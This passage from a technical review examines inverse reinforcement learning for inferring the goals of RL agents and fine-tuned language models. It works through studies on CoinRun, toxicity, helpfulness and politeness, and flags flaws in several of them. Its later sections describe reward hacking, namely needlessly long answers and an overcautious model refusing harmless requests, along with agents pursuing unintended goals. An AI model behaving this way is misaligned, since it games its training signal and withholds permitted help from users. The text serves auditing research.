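Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, reproduces these effects by simulating training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In the simplest version, each number is the value of one feature, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. The simulated agent reaches a lone object with probability p = exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)). Each training stage adjusts the numbers to increase

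p + τ × h(p)

where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome and τ sets how strongly the objective favours randomness. The slope of this objective is zero when v = 1/τ, so a full training stage brings the object's value to 1/τ and divides the change among its features.

For example, let τ = 0.5, so that the target is 2, and start every feature at 0:

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
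| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, training on red crosses leaves the values of blue and diamond unchanged. In the third, a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds the remaining 1 by raising red and cross by 0.5 each, so cross ends up at half its value in the first row. The last two rows differ only in the order of training.

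The full method adds a matrix that lets some features change faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and tested the predictions on training histories left out of the fit. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes (either object or neither) was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for giving each outcome the same probability and 0.207 for considering only the last training stage. Ignoring the order of the stages gave 0.155, so order explains little of the overall variation, though it matters for some pairs of objects.

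After being fitted only to single-stage agents, the method also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half the error from assuming equal probabilities. The best possible Boltzmann scores, fitted directly to each agent's own behaviour, left an error of 0.092. The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with one random seed for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that other seeds could have produced different preferences in individual agents.

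Predictions like these could provide the prior for Bayesian IRL. For the agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses, a prior based on the final training reward would give little weight to the hypothesis that the agent seeks blue objects. A prior based on the whole training history would give that hypothesis much more weight, so the observer would need fewer test mazes to confirm it.

### Learning several rewards for CoinRun

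Inferring a reward from limited data can fail in the same way as training an agent. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that infers what Alice wants from her past flight bookings, using weights for cost, stops and night flights. The weights (−1, −5, −3) and (1, −5, 2) both explain her choices, because she always took the non-stop flight. If the assistant picks the second set, it will book her an expensive night flight, although she dislikes high prices and night flights. A posterior would include both sets of weights until a new choice distinguished between them.

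Armstrong and colleagues tried to identify the intended goal in CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, as usual, then let it explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved. They gave it no reward in these levels and recorded up to 50 steps in each. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), compared the recorded images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the intended one by looking at one typical image for each.

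| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Runs or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, coin reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The ACE agent went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. ACE belongs to the company Aligned AI, and the paper does not explain how ACE arrives at the two rewards, so other researchers cannot easily check whether it would work as well elsewhere.

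Unlike IRL, ACE learns from rewards rather than behaviour. The person's choice between the rewards it produces identifies the goal the designers intended, not the goal an existing agent has learned. But an observer could use both rewards as candidates and compare them with the agent's actions on levels where the coin has moved. This would address part of the problem of missing hypotheses, since ACE produced "reach the end" without anyone suggesting it.

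### What a direct test would need

Few studies, if any, appear to have run a standard IRL algorithm on a network known to have learned an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues used scripted paths in their calculation, and Brown and Young fitted scores to outcomes rather than rewards to actions. *IR³* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely used IRL to audit language models after training.

A direct test would need agents whose learned goals researchers had established without IRL. Researchers could train one group of agents with the coin always at the end of the level and another with the coin in varied positions, using many random seeds for each. They would then record each agent on two separate sets of altered levels, using the first set of recordings to determine what the agent pursues and giving only the second to the IRL algorithm. Agents that got stuck or wandered in the first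 set would form a third group, for which the right answer would be that no candidate goal fits.

The algorithm's candidate goals should include "coin", "end of the level", "move right" and mixtures of these. The algorithm would also need a rationality model that suits trained networks. One option is to learn a policy for each candidate goal, as Elhadad and colleagues did, using reference agents that have verified goals and different seeds from the agents under test.

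Recordings from ordinary training levels would make a useful control. A sound Bayesian method given only these recordings should return its prior odds between "coin" and "end of the level". A method that strongly favored one goal would have a built-in bias, and it might still score perfectly if that bias happened to match the goals of the agents in the test. Methods that return a single reward, such as adversarial IRL, cannot show that both goals fit equally well, so researchers would have to run them repeatedly and see whether the answer changed.

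The small mazes are a better place to start than CoinRun, because an observer can compute the action values for every candidate object exactly in an 8 × 8 maze, while exact planning from CoinRun's images is infeasible. Brown and Young have also released their code and data. One could infer each agent's preferences from its individual moves in some mazes and use those preferences to predict which objects it reaches in others. With about 100 agents, a measured success rate of 90% would have a standard error of three percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether changing the rationality model makes a large difference.

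## Experiments on language models fine-tuned with a known reward

Researchers can also use language models to test goal inference against a known answer. They choose a reward model, which is a network that scores text, and fine-tune a copy of a base model by reinforcement learning, usually PPO, to produce high-scoring responses. An observer then compares the responses of the base and tuned models, infers a reward from the differences and checks it against the reward model. In most of these experiments, the reward model is a toxicity classifier, and the tuned model has learned to continue offensive prompts harmlessly.

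Most researchers treat each response as a single decision: the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends there. This means the observer has no planning problem to solve, and there is no later step to which potential shaping could move reward. The usual training objective also penalizes the tuned model for diverging from the base model, which gives a simple formula for the reward.

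### The log-ratio identity

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and let π(y | x) be the tuned model's probability. For each prompt, training looks for the π that maximises

E[R(x, y)] − τ × E[log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))]

Both averages run over the tuned model's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and τ sets how heavily training penalises it. (Most papers call this number β, but it corresponds to 1/β in the Boltzmann-rational model.) Now define a candidate solution

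π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/τ) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = τ × log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + τ × log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for R into the objective gives τ × log Z(x) minus τ times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. If the tuned model reaches this optimum, the reward equals τ times the log ratio of tuned to base probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt.

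Suppose the base model answers a prompt politely 80% of the time and rudely 20%, while the tuned model is polite 98% of the time. The log ratios of tuned to base probability are log(0.98/0.8) = 0.20 for the polite answer and log(0.02/0.2) = −2.30 for the rude one, a gap of 2.51. If τ is 0.1, the polite answer earned 0.1 × 2.51 = 0.25 more reward than the rude one. The gap between the tuned model's own log probabilities is larger, log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, because it includes log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 from the base model.

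An observer who doesn't know τ can't recover the scale of the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved in *IR³* that two rewards explain the difference between the models equally well if and only if they differ by a function of the prompt, so an observer also can't recover the constant added to the reward for each prompt. This constant is the one free number per state that Cao and colleagues identified. It matters little here, because the model never chooses its own prompt.

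The identity applies to whole responses and can mislead when used word by word. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that the log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in a fine-tuned model combines the task reward with the change in a value function from one token to the next. These changes cancel over a whole response but not at each token, so potential shaping again affects the reward inferred for individual tokens. In "not bad at all", a high log ratio for "not" may mean only that the word makes a well-rewarded ending possible.

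### When the observer can skip IRL

An observer who has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can run any response through both versions and subtract the log-probabilities. If training reached the optimum, this gives the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt, and fitting a reward to sampled responses adds no further information. Researchers who tune a model themselves always have both sets of weights, so their experiments test methods meant for harder cases. For example, an outside auditor may be able to collect responses but not probabilities, as Beigi and colleagues assume. An observer may also want a compact reward function whose parts people can inspect.

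The log ratio is a weak account of a model's goal because training usually stops short of the optimum, and the ratio then no longer matches the reward model's scores. Like the reward α log π(a | s), it also fits whatever the model does, including a habit of starting every answer with "Certainly". A simpler reward function can fail to fit the behaviour, so a good fit on new prompts is evidence for that function.

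### Detoxified models and the limits of classification

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied maximum-margin IRL to two detoxified Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Like Ng and Russell's original method, maximum-margin IRL favours wide margins. The researchers paired non-toxic outputs from the tuned model with toxic outputs from the base model. They trained a single linear layer on top of the base model's internal activations, and penalised the layer twice as heavily when it scored the toxic text higher.

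On a test set of 500 labelled sentences, half of them toxic, the reward inferred from the 70M model classified 84.15% correctly, and the reward inferred from the 410M model 88.52%. Both did slightly better than the true reward model. This is useful for building a toxicity filter, but it also shows that the inferred rewards differ from the true one, because an exact copy would make the same mistakes.

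High accuracy may also reveal little about the tuned models. Joselowitz and colleagues chose pairs in which the preferred text was non-toxic and the other toxic, which gave the algorithm the toxicity labels along with the behaviour. Their figures suggest that much of the accuracy came from these labels. Tuning cut the 70M model's rate of toxic continuations from 12.4% to 6.7%, but barely changed the 410M model's, which went from 23.7% to 22.2%. Yet the 410M model yielded the better classifier, even though its behaviour carried less information about the reward. The tuned model's outputs mattered somewhat, since accuracy fell to 50% for a badly tuned 70M model. A useful control would be to pair toxic and non-toxic outputs from the base model alone. If the resulting reward classified just as well, the method would be recovering toxicity in general rather than anything specific to the tuned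 model.

Sorting text into two classes is also a much weaker test than recovering a reward. Suppose the true reward is 0 for an insult, 1 for a helpful reply and 0.5 for a meaningless fragment. An inferred reward that assigns them 0, 1 and 5 respectively separates toxic from non-toxic text perfectly, but a model trained on it would produce meaningless fragments.

A smaller experiment by Joselowitz and colleagues did measure ranking. The 70M model learned to complete sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]" with pleasant adjectives instead of toxic ones. The inferred reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but its Kendall rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. Without ties, this would mean the two rewards agreed on the order of 70% of pairs, but the true reward has many ties because it mainly separates two classes. If it took only two values, even a perfect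 classifier with graded scores would reach just 0.71 on the most common version of this correlation. A correlation of 0.40 is poor even by that standard, though a two-valued reward is a weak test of ranking.

In the main experiment, training for 60 epochs produced 60 versions of the reward for the 70M model. Eight of them classified about equally well but gave different scores, with some giving toxic text heavy penalties and others mainly giving harmless text high scores. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, since users can choose the version that suits them, but someone inferring a goal can't use classification accuracy to choose between the versions. Part of the variety is also meaningless, because adding a constant to every score changes no preference. For the same reason, the 70M reward's positive average score for toxic sentences (1.07, against 11.06 for non-toxic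 ones) is not in itself a flaw, though the researchers consider it one.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, measured both classification and the inferred reward's distance from the true reward. The distance is a form of STARC that runs from 0 for equivalent scores to 2 for exact opposites. The team collected 20,000 pairs of responses for each model and always treated the tuned model's response as the preferred one, so the basic method needed no toxicity labels. Their failure-aware variants give extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally, and require a wider margin or a sharper preference on those pairs. One version identifies these pairs from the reward's scores, and the other uses toxicity labels.

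| Method, tested on Pythia-410M | F1 (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from own scores | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

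The two best classifiers are also the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that the version based on the reward's own scores has the smallest distance, but their table shows the reverse. If the scores were normally distributed, distances of 0.63 and 0.82 would correspond to correlations of about 0.80 and 0.66 with the true reward.

The table also conflicts with a theoretical claim in the same paper. Patel and colleagues prove that extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but they wrongly conclude from this that the distance to the true reward can't grow. The extra constraints may exclude the true reward. Both models sample their responses, so the tuned model's response is sometimes worse than the other model's. A constraint that makes the worse response score higher by a wide margin excludes the true reward, however it is scaled, and such pairs are especially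 likely to count as failures.

### A posterior over rewards for text

None of these methods tells the observer how uncertain the inferred reward is. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore used Bayesian IRL. They represented each response by a list of features φ, the average of a language model's internal activations, and wrote the reward as a weighted sum θ · φ. The prior on the weights θ is a Gaussian centred on zero. For the likelihood they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that the tuned model's response y beats the base model's response y′:

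P(y beats y′) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (R(y) − R(y′))))

The log-ratio identity supports this choice. If an observer sees one response from each model without knowing which is which, then by Bayes' rule the probability that y came from the tuned model depends on the difference between the two responses' log ratios. This probability is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula with α = 1/τ, so the rationality model is right for any tuned model that has reached the optimum. A wrong α only rescales the weights, provided the prior is wide enough to allow the new scale. The assumption that a weighted sum of fixed features can express the reward is more doubtful.

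The posterior has no exact formula, so Bou and colleagues approximated it with a separate Gaussian for each weight. They split the pairs into five equal rounds, used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next, and trained a new model on the average reward from the last round. For detoxification, the new model was about as harmless as one trained on the true reward. Training on the average reward from the first round gave much worse results, because the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And".

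They also tested the method on helpfulness, with a separate reward model for helpful answers.

| Measure | Toxicity, 1B model | Toxicity, 8B model | Helpfulness, 1B model | Helpfulness, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| F1 on single texts | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |

Pairwise accuracy is how often the inferred reward scores the tuned model's response above the base model's. A value of 0.73 is hard to interpret without knowing how well the true reward does on the same pairs. In the politeness example, both responses are polite in 78% of pairs, and the reward can't separate them in those pairs. Even the true reward would pick the tuned model's response only 59% of the time, counting ties as half right. Pairwise accuracy therefore depends on how much tuning changed the model as well as on how good the inference is. The F1 scores on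 single texts are clearer evidence that helpfulness is harder, and the larger model improved them very little.

Bou and colleagues describe the posterior's probabilities as well calibrated, but two of their figures are inconsistent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. An observer that gets 27.5% of pairs wrong must have a Brier score of at least 0.069, because each wrong pair adds at least 0.25 before averaging. They report 0.051 for helpfulness with the 1B model. They first adjusted the probabilities in a separate calibration step, which may explain the mismatch. If so, the score applies to the adjusted probabilities, not to the posterior.

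### Whether five rounds of updating reduce ambiguity

Bou and colleagues claim that updating in rounds reduces ambiguity about the reward. Their evidence is the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which measures the posterior's volume. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after one round and −897 after five, while pairwise accuracy hardly changed (0.760 and 0.752).

Given the same data, exact Bayesian updating produces the same result in five rounds as in one, because both multiply the prior by the same five likelihoods. The difference must therefore come from different amounts of data or from the approximation. The appendix that reports the comparison attributes the difference to the sequential procedure but does not give the number of pairs used in the single round.

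The drop of 701 in the log-determinant is also smaller than it looks, because with a separate Gaussian for each weight, the log-determinant is the sum of the log-variances. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal state, the drop averages 0.34 per weight. A typical variance then falls to e^−0.34 ≈ 71% of its single-round value, and a typical standard deviation to about 84%. This 16% reduction in uncertainty is useful, but it falls far short of the elimination of ambiguity that the appendix describes.

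More data could explain all of it. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and all the weights behave alike. The average variance is then e^(−196/2,048) ≈ 0.91 after the single round and e^(−897/2,048) ≈ 0.65 after five. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, adds up as data accumulate. It rises from 1 to 1.10 after the single round and to 1.55 after five, so the five rounds contributed about 5.5 times as much information as the single one. We would expect a ratio of about 5 if the single round used a fifth of the pairs. In discussing retraining, Bou and colleagues also contrast sequential updating with "single-round inference" and point to results from the first of the five rounds.

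If the single round did use all the pairs, the approximation is the likely cause. Each round ran for 3,000 optimisation steps, so the five-round version had 15,000 steps to converge. Running a single round on all the pairs until it converges would show which explanation is right.

Even with a correct log-determinant, the approximation can understate uncertainty, because giving each weight its own Gaussian ignores the correlations between weights. Suppose two features always take the same value, so the data constrain only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data add a precision of 100 to each, the standard deviation of the difference between the weights should stay at its prior value of 1.41, but the approximation gives 0.14, which is ten times too small. Features taken from a language model's activations are often correlated, so this may be a serious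 problem in practice.

The posterior helped flag unusual text. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the altered cases from the rest with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average reward scored 0.63 to 0.70. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data, and they conclude that the posterior indicates where it is unreliable. However, the reward is a weighted sum of features, so its variance is Σ σᵢ²φᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i and φᵢ is the value of feature i. The features have an average of zero, so this variance grows with distance from the typical response whatever the model's goal is.

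### Reconstructing rewards to detect reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network of about 98 million parameters. For each prompt, they took one response from the tuned model and four from the base model, and trained the network to identify the tuned model's response. The network picks response i with probability exp(R(yᵢ)) divided by the sum of exp(R(yⱼ)) over all five responses. The unknown constant Z(x) and the base model's probabilities both cancel, so the observer needs only samples. A perfectly trained network would learn the log ratio plus a constant for each prompt. Researchers with access to both models' weights could therefore calculate this target directly and measure how far the network's output differs from it.

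They tuned Llama-2-7B on five different reward models and compared each reconstructed reward with the original. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction lists all of them as 0.89 or above. The reconstructed and original rewards scored the same response higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. For one of the reward models, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 training examples to 0.89 with 50,000, but doubling the data from there did not improve it further.

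New models trained on the reconstructed rewards behaved much like the original tuned models. GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by using the log ratio itself as the reward, came slightly closer to the original models' behaviour. Beigi and colleagues accept the slightly larger gap because they want a separate reward function that they can break down into parts.

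They do so with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features. They can then write the reward as a sum of contributions from individual features. They collect examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores from a flawed reward model without giving better answers, and flag every feature that raises the reward on these examples and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual.

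For a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, they flagged 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious model, they flagged 19 features related to refusals, hedging and mentions of safety. The total contribution of the flagged features identified hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the flawed reward model's own score and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as checking the length. Training against the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

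These results don't show that the method can discover an unexpected goal. It needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so the observer must already know what the problem looks like. The reward models in these experiments also gave high scores to long or cautious answers, so the language models that produced such answers had learned what their training reward favoured. The fault was in the training reward, unlike in CoinRun, where a reconstruction that matched the training reward would have been wrong about the agent.

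### Fitting a model of polite speech

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used a model that psychologists had developed to explain human politeness. In one of their scenarios, a speaker has tasted a friend's cake and privately rates it from 1 to 5 stars. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight remarks, four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The cognitive model assumes that the speaker chooses each remark with probability proportional to exp(α × utility), and that the utility is a weighted sum of three parts:

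- Informational utility is the log-probability that the listener infers the true rating.
- Social utility is the number of stars that the listener infers on average.
- Presentational utility is higher when the remark makes the speaker seem to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness.

A simplified example without the third part shows how a speaker's choices reveal the weights. The cake deserves 1 star. After "terrible", the listener gives 1 star a probability of 0.9 and 2 stars a probability of 0.1. After "not amazing", the listener considers 1, 2, 3 and 4 stars equally likely. The informational utility is log 0.9 = −0.11 for "terrible" and log 0.25 = −1.39 for "not amazing", and the social utilities are 1.1 and 2.5. With α = 4, a speaker who gives information a weight of 0.7 and kindness a weight of 0.3 says "terrible" 87% of the time. With the weights swapped, the speaker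 says "not amazing" 92% of the time.

Murthy and colleagues used counts of each language model's choices to compute a joint posterior over the three weights, the rationality parameter α, and the balance that the speaker wants to project. This is inverse planning with a short list of values, and it infers α along with the goal. The projected balance runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. In models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a small amount of reasoning before answering raised this balance by about 0.23.

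There are no known correct values to check these weights against. Nobody programmed a value for kindness into the commercial models, and their developers have not made the training rewards public. Murthy and colleagues also studied open models, some of which they had trained on a known reward model, but a reward model's scores aren't divided into information, kindness and presentation.

The researchers could still check whether the weights moved in the expected direction. The informational weight rose when they told the models to be informative. It fell when the models were told to make the listener feel good, and the projected balance shifted sharply towards kindness. These shifts were larger than the corresponding shifts in people. As a second check, the researchers compared open models and found that training on a data set that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions led to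 a higher informational weight than training on one that emphasises harmlessness. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than the data set or the training algorithm, and most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

The evidence that the cognitive model fits is weaker. Its mean squared error on held-out choices was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameter values. Random parameters are easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't show whether other values would explain the choices better. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the goals used to describe people may not be the best ones for describing language models. They suggest applying the method to models that researchers have deliberately trained to flatter users, because the goals of those models would be at least partly known.

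### Larger models and multi-step agents

The largest model that Bou and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues call testing models with more than 70 billion a necessary next step. Højmark and colleagues identified known goals in a version of gpt-oss-120b by changing what the model believed instead of fitting a reward to its responses. Larger models may help the observer. In the toxicity test, the F1 score was about 0.10 higher with 8 billion parameters than with 1 billion. The features came from the language model under study, so this gain may reflect better features for the observer, clearer behaviour from the tuned model, or both.

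The one-step formula doesn't cover agents that act repeatedly, because their actions also affect which states they meet next. Okcu and colleagues tested a form of IRL on such an agent, gpt-oss-20b, in a grid world, and the inferred reward predicted fewer than half of the agent's moves. In a second experiment, which used a four-room grid, a model fitted to the agent's own actions predicted 45.4% of held-out actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with a planner's optimal ones and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 96.0%. The main obstacle is therefore how the agent chooses its actions, not the features. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the agent sampled its responses at random, so even a perfect model couldn't predict every action.

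The choice of β matters little here, because the weights can rescale the values. The definition of the state is a more likely source of error, because the fitted model treats each move as a response to the grid, but the agent writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before it moves. Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, then forced the agent to choose. The agent gave the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action from the decision that supplied the grid only 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they added one sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct. When the agent's probability for the action it would eventually have taken was below 0.7, it always switched to the second choice. When that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases.

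Adding the reasoning to the state would not solve the problem, because the agent has almost always chosen its move by the time the reasoning ends. The observer has to treat the reasoning and the move as one choice and count moves over repeated runs, as Arghal and colleagues did.
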